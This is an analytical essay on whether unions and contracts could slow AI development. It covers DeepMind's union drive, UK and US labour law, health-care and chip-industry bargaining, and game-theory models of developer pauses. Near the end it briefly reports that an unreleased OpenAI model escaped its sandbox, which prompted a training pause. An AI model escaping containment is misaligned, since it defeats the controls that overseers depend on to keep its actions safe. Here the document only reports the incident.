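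In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked Google to recognize it and a second union, Unite, as representatives of DeepMind's London staff. The CWU's members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of the request. Only union members voted, and the union did not say how many there were, so the result doesn't show how the rest of the staff felt. Estimates of how many staff the unions would represent range from about 1,000 to 1,200.

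The union members had four main demands:

- Google should stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore the pledge it had removed.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

They also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini but might continue other work. One DeepMind employee told The National (2026) that members would consider this if the company ignored concerns they raised through the union.

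Google refused to recognize the union on May 19 but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. That opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the union presented the offer as progress and said it expected a formal ballot of staff within months.

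After the talks failed, the two unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that can order a British employer to recognize a union. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarizes WIRED's report. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one.

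The staff had not voted by December 1, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described the ballot as upcoming. WIRED had reported only that staff expected the vote in the coming months.

The organizers wrote to colleagues that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". That could include a pause, but their specific demands all concern who uses the technology and who has to work on it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, resigned publicly in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse.

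### How staff could win recognition

The CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for applications received from October 30, 2026. The DeepMind unions applied about two weeks after that date. They must show that at least 10% of the workers they want to represent are union members. If more than half are members, the CAC can usually recognize the unions without a ballot. Otherwise it holds a ballot, and the unions need a majority of those who vote.

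There is no minimum turnout, so if 300 of 1,200 staff voted, 151 of them could win recognition for everyone. The organizers hope that more than half the office will vote, because a union that won with the support of an eighth of the staff could bargain for all of them but would struggle to stop their work.

The procedure is slow compared with AI development. The CAC has 10 working days to accept an application. The two sides then have 20 working days to agree which workers the union would represent. If they can't agree, the CAC has another 10 to decide. A ballot requires 10 working days' notice and can take up to 20 more to hold. These stages add up to 14 weeks, so a disputed application made on November 12 would produce a result in late February 2027 if nobody extended a deadline. The two sides could then spend another 10 weeks settling how they will negotiate.

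Losing a ballot would set the staff back much further, because a union that loses can't apply again for substantially the same group of workers for three years. If the union lost in late February 2027, DeepMind's staff would have to wait until about the end of February 2030, by which time AI might be doing much more of their work.

The new rules make it harder for an employer to obstruct a campaign. Google must give the CAC a list of the workers involved, and if it defies an order to correct a failure to comply, the CAC can recognize the unions without a vote. Unions also have a new right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let Prospect, a union that is not part of the DeepMind application, recruit at its British offices.

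Fear of speaking out is another obstacle. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's contracts barred researchers for life from criticizing the company, and that the company is looking to change this after Liguori made her contract public. The current employees who spoke to Steinhorn and WIRED did so anonymously.

American AI researchers have organized much less. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations are union members, compared with about 10% elsewhere in the economy. The Alphabet Workers Union has recruited at Google's parent company since 2021, but its early election wins came from groups such as Google Fiber shop workers in Kansas City (Fortune, 2022). These were a few employees of a subcontractor, and they could not have delayed an AI model by striking.

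### Pay, hours and holidays

DeepMind argues that even a recognized union could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts or technologies its members work on. The company is right about its legal obligations, because under compulsory recognition the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits bargaining to those three subjects and any others that both sides agree to add. The employer must also consult the union about training, but this means courses for staff, not the training of AI models.

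DeepMind used the same terms when it refused in May. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) quotes a spokesperson telling AFP that the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". The staff had asked for an ethics body and a right of refusal, but the company answered only the part of the request that the law could force on it.

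The statutory list better suited an earlier campaign, in which CWU and Unite sought recognition across Google UK after the 2023 layoffs. Staff were also unhappy about pay and grievance procedures at the time. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions took that case to the CAC too, but DeepMind said in May 2026 that Google UK still had no recognized union.

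Compulsory recognition would therefore give DeepMind's staff regular meetings with management and a union that could call a strike, but no right to negotiate over a pause. If the CAC has to set the bargaining procedure, a court can order either side to follow it, but the order would only require Google to negotiate, not to agree to anything.

A pause clause would also be harder to enforce in Britain than in the United States, where a union can go to arbitration and then to court if an employer breaks its contract. Under the 1992 Act, a British collective agreement is legally enforceable only if it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be. DeepMind's staff would therefore have to win the pause and also persuade Google to make it legally binding.

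### Strikes over what the company builds

British staff can strike over more subjects than the three their employer has to discuss. A union that calls a strike is asking its members to break their employment contracts, and the employer could normally sue it for that. The law protects the union from being sued if the strike concerns a trade dispute and the union has held a proper ballot and given notice.

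The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects on a set list. The list includes terms and conditions, dismissals, discipline, and how work and duties are divided among workers, but not the nature of the employer's products.

In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal decided that there was no trade dispute when a union planned to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. But Lord Denning suggested that the union could have asked for a condition in its members' contracts that they need not take part in such broadcasts. If the BBC had refused to negotiate over that condition, he suggested, there might have been a trade dispute.

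Parliament narrowed the definition in 1982 by adding the words "wholly or mainly", and the courts soon applied them to telephone engineers who refused to connect Mercury, a new private rival to British Telecom. The engineers' union said its members feared for their jobs. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal concluded from the union's letters and documents that the union probably couldn't prove this, because the evidence pointed to political opposition to the government's policies. A union therefore can't rely on the wording of its demand if its own papers show another motive.

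These cases suggest how a court might treat three demands by DeepMind's staff:

- No employee has to work on a military project. This concerns the duties of the job and follows Lord Denning's suggestion closely, so a strike for it would probably be lawful.
- Google must end its contract with the Pentagon. This concerns Google's choice of customer. The union would have to show that the dispute was mainly about what its members had to do at work.
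- Google must stop training the next Gemini model for six months. This concerns the product, and a strike for it would probably be unlawful unless the union could connect it to its members' jobs or duties.

Staff could turn the last demand into one like the first by asking for the right to refuse work on any model above a certain size until an outside body had approved its safety plan. This would work much like a pause if nearly everyone used the right, but if only a quarter did, Google could give the work to the rest.

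Under the Act, British staff can strike over a decision made in California only if it is likely to affect their own jobs or conditions. They also can't strike to support staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, because that would be secondary action. A union that wanted every developer to stop at once would need a separate lawful dispute at each company.

British strikers have more protection than the print workers had at Wapping, because Parliament has since made it unfair to dismiss workers for joining a lawful, official strike. But this protection depends on there being a trade dispute, so it would help least in a strike openly about a pause.

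### Who can bargain in the United States

Some of the staff with the most power to stop a training run have no right to bargain under American law. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, meaning people with authority to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps. They must exercise that authority with independent judgment and in the employer's interest. A research lead who decides what six colleagues will work on next month could easily qualify.

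US labor law doesn't protect supervisors' right to unionize, but an engineer who directs six AI agents probably wouldn't count as a supervisor, since the definition refers to authority over other employees. If so, a company could not remove its engineers from a union simply by giving each of them a team of agents, which may become important as researchers spend more of their time managing software.

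The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, meaning employees who use some discretion in making or carrying out the employer's policies. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it ruled 5–4 that a university's professors were managers because they effectively controlled its courses, teaching methods and admissions. The Court distinguished them from professionals who use their judgment only within the projects assigned to them.

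Most researchers at an AI developer would probably be in the latter group. A researcher who tests training methods on an assigned project can join a union, but one who sits on a committee that decides whether to train a model may be a manager. DeepMind's staff want union seats in the company's ethics and deployment reviews. At an American developer, staff who filled such seats could lose their right to bargain.

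A bigger obstacle than the exclusions is that a pause would probably be a permissive subject of bargaining, because the decision to train a more capable model looks like product design. The union could propose a pause but could not strike over it, and a developer that agreed to one could drop it when the contract expired.

A union might argue that a dangerous model threatens its own members' safety, since workplace safety is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Under American law, workers who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, but those conditions must exist at the place of employment. A lab worker exposed to a pathogen would have a reasonable case, but a researcher who thinks a model could harm the whole world in two years would have a much weaker one, because the danger is no greater in the office than anywhere else.

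Research strikes are risky in the United States too. The law generally protects workers who stop work completely, but not those who stay on the payroll and refuse part of their duties. American staff who kept working on other projects but refused to improve Gemini could lose their jobs. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees, by the organizers' count, after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

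### Bargaining over researchers' own jobs

Both legal systems treat a dispute over jobs more favourably than a dispute over the product. The telephone engineers might have won if they could have proved that they feared redundancy. Under the *Fibreboard* ruling, an American employer may have to bargain before it replaces researchers with AI agents.

Researchers may find it easiest to bargain over limits on automating their own work. For example, a union at an AI developer could propose two clauses. The first would bar the company from using AI agents to run experiments unless a named employee had designed each one and reviewed the results. The second would bar it from cutting research staff because of automation during the contract. Both resemble terms that other unions have won, such as human oversight at Politico and a required crew for each crane on the East Coast docks.

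The first clause would slow development if AI agents could otherwise run experiments faster than people could review them. It would apply to automated AI research, one of the activities that advocates of a pause most want to restrict. It would not stop the company from training a larger model with its existing staff and methods.

The union's concern about jobs would have to be sincere. If its internal messages described the clause as a way to stop superintelligence, a British court might treat the dispute as it did the telephone engineers'. A company that expected large profits from automated research could also offer each researcher several years' pay to drop the clause, and researchers who cared mainly about their jobs would have good reason to accept.

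### How many want a pause

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter with 1,134 initial signers, is the best evidence that many AI staff want to slow down. The signers asked government for tools to control the pace of AI development and did not threaten to stop work.

That is a large number for a small profession, and it shows that many insiders do not regard the current pace as safe or inevitable. But signing carried little risk compared with a strike, and it didn't commit the signers to slowing down on their own. A researcher can consistently want the government to restrain every developer and still oppose a strike at one company, since the strike might help its rivals.

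It also made sense for the signers to appeal to government because they worked for competing companies, and no single employer could have given them what they wanted. By contrast, dockers who want an extra worker on each crane can get that from the employers they bargain with.

AI staff have threatened to leave together once before, and they won. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left.

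The staff had no union, contract or strike fund. They succeeded because almost all of them signed, the company would have been worth very little without them, and Microsoft had promised them jobs. This is strong evidence that researchers were hard to replace in 2023.

The OpenAI staff's threat to resign in 2023 is much better evidence that they had bargaining power than that they would use it for a pause. The board had not tried to pause development, but two of its members were closely associated with concern about AI risk, and the staff sided with Sam Altman, who was expanding the company quickly. Microsoft had also offered them jobs where they could continue the same work. Staff who resigned to force a pause would have no comparable option unless they joined a rival, which would undermine the pause.

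OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many of them may still have signed the letter calling for his return out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

AI company staff who own shares in their employer could lose money by winning a pause, a problem dockers never had. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of stock in an AI developer, and a six-month pause reduces the company's value by 15%. The researcher loses $600,000 if the strike succeeds, in addition to any pay lost during it. The East Coast dockers lost three days' wages in 2024 and won a 62% raise. A researcher who strikes for a pause is giving up money to protect other people as well as themselves.

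Some staff would bargain for a pause. Liguori gave up a job at DeepMind on principle, and wealthy employees can afford to go without pay for longer than most strikers. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers worry more about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement. The same employee thought that Anthropic's staff were unusually loyal to its chief executive, but that some were interested in organizing over the concentration of power in the company. These impressions of Anthropic are weak evidence because they come from an employee of a rival.

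A union might make a company more cautious even if its members were no more cautious than its managers, because a risky project would then need both groups to agree. But this works only if the union has a say over the project, which neither British nor American law requires an employer to give it. Union members who feared for their jobs or the value of their shares could also press for faster development or lobby against a government pause.

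### What a strike would stop

DeepMind's researchers and their managers seem to think the staff would be hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing people and hasn't had layoffs in years. New recruits take time to train, and the technology may have changed by the time they are ready. Liguori argued that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their developers "cannot afford strikes".

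Other Google staff are less confident. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Both views may be right, since a company can dismiss many ordinary engineers and still compete fiercely for a few hundred leading researchers. A union would have much more power if those researchers joined it.

Most of Google would keep working during a London strike. Computer Weekly notes that DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, and staff there could take over some of the work. The models already on the market would also keep running for a while. WIRED described the roughly 1,000 staff in the proposed union as working in product-focused roles, so a strike might delay new versions of Gemini and drive away customers. That could pressure Google even if research continued.

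The larger uncertainty is how much of the strikers' work AI could do. Suppose all of a developer's researchers contribute equally and half of them strike. Research output falls by 40% if AI agents can do a fifth of the strikers' work, but by only 10% if the agents can do four-fifths of it.

This calculation may understate the effect of a strike. If only a person can choose which experiments to run or spot that a result is wrong, the rest of the work may have to wait for that person. A few strikers could then hold up a great deal of automated research, as a few crane operators can hold up a port. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code coming from Claude shows how quickly one of its researchers' main tasks has been automated, but it doesn't show that Claude could replace 80% of those researchers.

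Film actors' 2026 contract limits the use of digital replicas during a strike. An AI researchers' union could ask for a similar rule barring the company from giving strikers' work to AI agents. The union would have to win this rule before calling a strike, while the company still had reason to make concessions in exchange for its staff's cooperation.

DeepMind's organizers see the same time pressure and told Steinhorn that staff should unionize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. AI researchers are better placed than New York's printers were to notice the change coming, because they measure what the models can do. They also have less time to act, since the procedure DeepMind's staff have just begun might not produce a first negotiation until May 2027, and that negotiation would only have to cover pay, hours and holidays.

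## Whether unions outside the AI companies could slow AI

Workers outside the AI companies could try to slow AI by limiting its use where they work, stopping production of the chips and data centers it runs on, or pressing governments to restrict it. They have some advantages over AI researchers, since more of them belong to unions and some have jobs that every developer depends on. But they don't train the models, so they could affect AI development only indirectly.

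### What Kaiser Permanente's unions won

Kaiser Permanente is an American not-for-profit that runs hospitals and clinics and insures 12.9 million people. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached an AI agreement in August 2025, after more than 150 hours of talks that the researchers observed. Kochan had presented ideas to both sides beforehand, and both could comment on a draft of the study. The study praises the deal, so its criticisms deserve particular attention.

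The agreement, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), has four main terms:

- Task force: five union and five management members discuss AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. They can make recommendations but have no power to block a project.
- Frontline teams: Kaiser already has more than 3,500 teams of staff and managers who work on improving their own departments. They will get training to propose uses for new technology.
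- Monitoring: Kaiser must inform the union of any new AI that it will use to monitor productivity or performance.
- Professional judgment: AI should complement it, "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate".

The unions had asked for more, including a role from the "inception" of each project, when managers first decide what problem the technology should solve. Some managers thought implementation planning was the earliest realistic stage, and one warned that promising involvement at inception could lead to many grievances because the word was hard to define. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, but managers said compiling one might not be feasible.

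None of the terms requires Kaiser to delay anything, and the two sides listed "accelerated" implementation of AI among the outcomes they expected. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's statement of shared values contains no clear, enforceable guardrails. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) claims a joint commitment that AI will support workers and "not replace" them, but the AI agreement contains no such promise. An older job-security agreement that remains in force does protect Kaiser's workers against layoffs.

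That older agreement probably made the AI talks easier. Negotiators mentioned job security only briefly because they had already dealt with it elsewhere. Germany's works councils protected jobs without reducing the number of robots, which also suggests that workers with secure jobs have less reason to resist new machines.

The Alliance's members struck for five days in October 2025, and one of its unions struck again for four weeks early in 2026. Both strikes came during a dispute over pay and other economic terms, after the two sides had settled the AI terms. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5% raise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October. Kaiser stopped bargaining nationally in February, so the AI terms became an addendum to each local contract. In April, Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced that workers had ratified 52 of these contracts.

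Kochan and colleagues think Kaiser could also influence AI developers, because such a large customer can ask for tools that help staff instead of replacing them. If developers agreed, they would build different products for hospitals, but they would have no reason to train their models more slowly.

### Refusals in Canada

Some Canadian employers have refused to negotiate over AI at all. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of British Columbia's labour federation, accusing employers of "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language". The province's teachers asked for a committee to discuss AI, and their representative said the employer would not even talk about it.

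In talks that began in October 2025, the staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology proposed adding AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change and creating a joint committee. It also wanted to require the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. The institute's vice-president, Chris Hudson, said AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The union wasn't persuaded, but AI was not its top priority, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May 2026.

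Hudson's argument is a reasonable objection to a clause that tries to list every forbidden tool. It is much weaker against a committee that can consider new tools as they appear, or a rule that a person must review dismissals however the software works. British Columbia's film technicians already have a contract that defines generative AI and requires the employer to consult the union before deploying a tool. Some of its wording dates from 2023, and Braunwarth, who also works for that union, says it "holds up" but needs revising.

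In Ontario, arbitrators rejected a union's proposal that hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI. Hospital workers there cannot strike, so if talks fail, an arbitration board writes the disputed terms of the contract, a process called interest arbitration. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes the ruling, which was issued on August 17, 2026, and covered 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. The board thought the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

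The hospital workers therefore kept some protection, but they will have to show that a particular AI tool falls under a contract article written for older technology. An interest arbitrator who sees no need for even a duty to give notice is unlikely to give a union a new power to delay AI.

### How much demand unions could withhold

Union limits on the use of AI could slow its development if they reduced AI companies' revenue enough to delay training. But only about a tenth of American workers have a union, and fewer than 4% of those in computer and mathematical occupations do, even though people in these jobs use AI heavily.

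If business spending on AI were spread evenly across American workers and every unionized employer cut its spending in half, total spending would fall by 5%. If spending would otherwise double every year, it would reach any given level about 27 days late. If unions covered only 4% of the spending rather than 10%, the delay would be about ten days.

Even that probably overstates the effect on training. Developers also sell to consumers and customers abroad, and they pay for much of their training with investors' money. Investors might react more strongly if they believed that hospitals, schools and governments, where unions are relatively strong, would never buy much AI. But no union in these cases has asked an employer to halve its use of AI, and Kaiser's 3,500 teams may well find reasons to buy more.

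### Strikes at the memory-chip makers

AI processors need very fast memory beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of it comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and from the American company Micron, which has large plants in Taiwan. Unlike a strike by one AI developer's researchers, a long strike at one of these companies could affect every developer that needs new chips, including rivals in different countries.

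Samsung's workers came close to such a strike in 2026. Union membership rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 the following April (JURIST, *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*, 2026). About 40,000 workers rallied on April 23 (Turki, *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits*, 2026). They wanted Samsung to remove the cap on bonuses and give its chip workers 15% of operating profit.

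Protesters skipped that night's shift. The union said output fell by 58% at Samsung's foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and by 18% in memory chips, according to Farooqui (2026). These figures cover only eight hours and come from the union, which wanted the strike to look powerful.

The union then planned an 18-day strike by nearly 48,000 members, starting on May 21. If memory output had fallen by 18% throughout the strike, Samsung would have lost just over three days' production, or about 0.9% of a year's output. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared a complete shutdown. In that case it would have lost 18 days' production, or about 5% of a year's output, plus any production lost while restarting.

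The South Korean government intervened before the strike began. The labour minister joined the negotiations in person, which is highly unusual in a dispute at a single company. Officials also threatened to use emergency powers to force a settlement, according to WDEF's *Samsung’s union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management*. Digital Today reported fears that losses could reach 100 trillion won, about $67 billion. The two sides reached a deal on May 20, and the union called off the strike.

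The deal gave some workers far more than others. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) puts the bonus for some employees at US$400,000. Staff in the division that makes phones and appliances got 6 million won each, about US$4,000. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that so many members then left the union that it lost its majority status.

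Micron's unions in Taiwan then made similar demands. The company offered bonuses of up to 68 months' pay, but the unions wanted 83 months' pay and 15% of operating profit, according to The Straits Times' *Micron’s Taiwan workers threaten strike* (2026). After mediation failed in September, the union in Taoyuan called a strike for October 20, according to The Straits Times' *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates* (2026).

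These workers wanted a larger share of the profits from the AI boom and did not want it to end. A worker whose bonus depends on operating profit would lose money if developers bought fewer chips, much as a researcher with stock in an AI company would from a pause. When these unions win their members a larger share of profits, they also increase what those members would lose if AI slowed down.

South Korean chip workers might not have the right to strike over AI development. 권 (2026) reports in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* that the labour ministry has since issued guidance excluding bonuses tied to a fixed share of company profit from labour disputes. If workers cannot lawfully strike over their own bonuses, they would have an even weaker claim to strike over what Samsung's customers do with its chips.

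A chip strike would also slow AI development only indirectly. Developers could keep training models on the chips they already had, and the chip makers could try to make up lost production afterwards. To hold back development for long, the strikers would have to stay out after their savings ran out and their government stopped tolerating the strike.

### Why electricians want data centres

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), an American union, could in principle delay data centres because its members wire them. But its president, Kenneth Cooper, wrote in a 2025 statement quoted by Mills Rodrigo that AI, electrification and clean energy had created "a historic opportunity" for the union to grow.

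Construction unions gain members and work when companies build more. Electricians who install cables in data centres already earn wages from the AI boom, and AI is a much more distant threat to their jobs than to those of clerks or translators. If construction stopped, electricians would lose work immediately, and the halt would mainly protect other people.

American law would also limit these unions. Electricians can strike against their own contractor over pay, but the ban on secondary pressure would stop them from pressing the contractor to drop an AI developer as a customer. Power company workers could rarely cut off a data centre without endangering supplies to homes and hospitals. A strike on that scale would probably lead the president to seek an injunction, as presidents have done to reopen the West Coast ports.

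### What kind of pause union leaders want

In 2026 the leaders of several large American unions appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, who was calling for a pause on AI development until there were adequate safety nets for workers who lose their jobs. Wilkins, in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, describes the union leaders as renewing the call for a pause.

In their own quoted remarks, the union leaders were less specific, and none called for a halt to training. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions, called a race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted the working class to get its "fair share". Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted Congress and the administration to make sure that humans, not robots or chatbots, are in charge of society.

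Sanders's condition for ending the pause also differs from what people worried about dangerous AI would want. Congress could meet that condition with generous unemployment pay and retraining, and development could then resume even if the models were no safer. The pause would work like a buyout, with the government paying instead of the employer. Safety campaigners and unions could support the same bill at first, but they would disagree about when to lift the pause.

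Unions' other demands mostly concern deployment. Participants at the AFL-CIO's AI summit in March 2026 concentrated on data privacy, worker monitoring, and the use of algorithms in personnel decisions, according to Kochan and colleagues. National Nurses United opposes "unproven or unsafe AI in clinical settings", as quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage*. A hospital could meet the nurses' demand by testing a tool properly before using it, and the tool's developer could keep training the next version in the meantime.

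The Teamsters' campaign against driverless trucks goes further, because it seeks to ban a use of AI outright. It has had little success with governors. Colorado's governor vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill in 2025, and California's had already vetoed such bills twice. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mills Rodrigo that the union doesn't oppose technology that "enhances work", but will fight technology meant only to cut labour costs if workers don't share the gains. Even a successful ban would close only one market for one kind of AI.

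Unions also disagree about how closely to work with AI companies. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American Federation of Teachers a combined $23 million over five years to fund free AI training for teachers. That is only about $2.50 a year for each of its 1.8 million members, and Weingarten still appeared with Sanders. But the union is helping its members use AI while its president warns about it.

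The sharpest conflict may be over building data centres. Wilkins reports that Sanders has also proposed legislation to halt their construction across the United States. A halt would slow AI development more directly than any clause in a hospital contract, but it would take work from members of the electricians' union.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

Some supporters of organized labour want to extend workers' influence well beyond unionized workplaces. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* argues that workers need power on the same scale as companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. Two ways to build it are sectoral bargaining and industry standard boards.

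A sectoral bargaining agreement covers all or most of an industry, often including employers that took no part in the talks. Hollywood's multi-employer agreements bind only the companies that sign them. Kochan and colleagues report that unions in Norway, Finland, Germany and Spain have negotiated national or sector-wide agreements on AI.

An industry standards board can reach a similar result without a union contract. A government appoints representatives of workers and employers, who set or recommend minimum pay and conditions for everyone in the industry. California created a board for fast-food chains in 2023.

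If a standards board for hospitals required a nurse to check every AI recommendation about a patient's care, the rule would apply even to hospitals without unions, so no hospital could save money by skipping the check. Wider coverage would also make limits on demand more effective. If every American employer halved its spending on AI, rather than only the unionized tenth, spending that doubles annually would fall to its level a year earlier, instead of 27 days earlier. That would probably affect training budgets, though few unions want limits anywhere near that strict.

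A board for the AI industry itself could affect AI development more directly. It might adopt the limit on automated experiments that a researchers' union could seek at one company. The limit would then bind every developer in the country at once, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by following it, although foreign developers could ignore it.

But a board with authority only over pay and conditions could not forbid a training run. A legislature would have to give it that power, and a legislature willing to do so could restrict training directly.

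## Whether AI developers could bind one another by contract

AI developers could also try to limit themselves, without a union or a legislature. Rival shipping lines and rival film studios have accepted common limits on new technology for decades, but always in a contract with a union. Developers would have to make a similar agreement work among competitors alone.

### How bargaining together binds competitors

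In multi-employer bargaining, competitors accept the same terms at the same time. A shipping line that alone agreed to pay a royalty on containers would have lost customers to lines that paid nothing. Once every line in the employers' association paid it, the royalty raised all their costs and gave no line an advantage over the others. Similarly, a film studio that pays an actor for the days of work that a digital replica replaces can expect the other studios in its association to do the same.

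The association is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it hard to go back on a decision. American law helps by limiting when members can leave. An employer can withdraw before talks begin, but afterwards it generally needs the union's consent, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Charles D. Bonanno Linen Service v. NLRB* (1982) that an impasse doesn't release it. Associations can still break down. New York's newspaper publishers settled with the printers within weeks of Dorothy Schiff's departure in 1963.

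The union does much of the enforcement, because it has members at every company and can strike any employer that refuses to renew terms its rivals have accepted. It also wants the limit to last. Shipping lines might have been glad to stop paying the royalty, but they needed the dockers' consent. Developers that signed a pause only with each other could agree to cancel it after one bad quarter without needing anyone else's consent.

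### Two developers and a third that never signs

Suppose developers A and B can each pause or continue. The scores below are invented and combine a company's profits with its share of the harm if a dangerous model gets out of control.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A continues | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, they each end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had paused.

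A contract can change the outcome by penalizing a developer that continues. If the penalty is certain, any amount above 1 point makes pausing the better choice. If a secret breach has only a one-in-four chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed 4 points, for the same reason that a union needs heavier fines where it can't see violations.

Anthropic's stated preferences don't fit this table. The company expects that it would slow down or stop if its rivals verifiably did, which implies that it would score less than 3 by racing ahead alone. If B had the same preferences, neither company would want to break a joint pause. The problem would then be much easier, because they would need proof of each other's restraint but no penalty. However, a company that planned to cheat would claim the same preferences, so careful drafters would include the penalty anyway.

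Suppose there is also a developer C, which starts some months behind and never signs. C catches up while A and B pause, and suppose A and B each lose a quarter of a point for every month of the pause as a result.

| Length of pause | A's score if A and B pause | A's score if both continue | Penalty needed to keep A in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 | 1 | More than 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1 | More than 2 |
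| 8 months | 1 | 1 | More than 3 |
| 12 months | 0 | 1 | More than 4 |

A longer pause needs a larger penalty because staying in costs more. Beyond eight months, A and B would both be better off without a contract. The exact limit depends on the invented numbers, and it would be longer if each extra month also made the next model safer.

Chinese companies are the most obvious competitors that such a contract might not bind. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies ignored a six-week pause, it would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A year-long pause could use up all of it. The loss might be smaller, since followers learn from the leaders' published methods and models' outputs, and would have less to copy during a pause.

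Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much such a lead matters. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. A small advantage in models may not outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. If he is right, C's progress hurts A and B less than they fear, and they could accept a longer pause.

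If C has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, it can't recall the copies. Even if C joined the pause later, others could go on improving the model. The East Coast dockers could put pressure on outsiders because the shipping lines owned the containers that consolidators needed. AI developers could try something similar by jointly refusing to sell C computing power or access to their models, but a joint refusal to deal with a competitor carries its own serious antitrust risks.

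### What the developers did in 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, but each acted alone. In February, however, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, a decision critics cited in a November statement reported by The Next Web. Anthropic could drop them without anyone's permission, whereas a shipping line needed a union's permission to end the container royalty.

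OpenAI paused training twice. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability.

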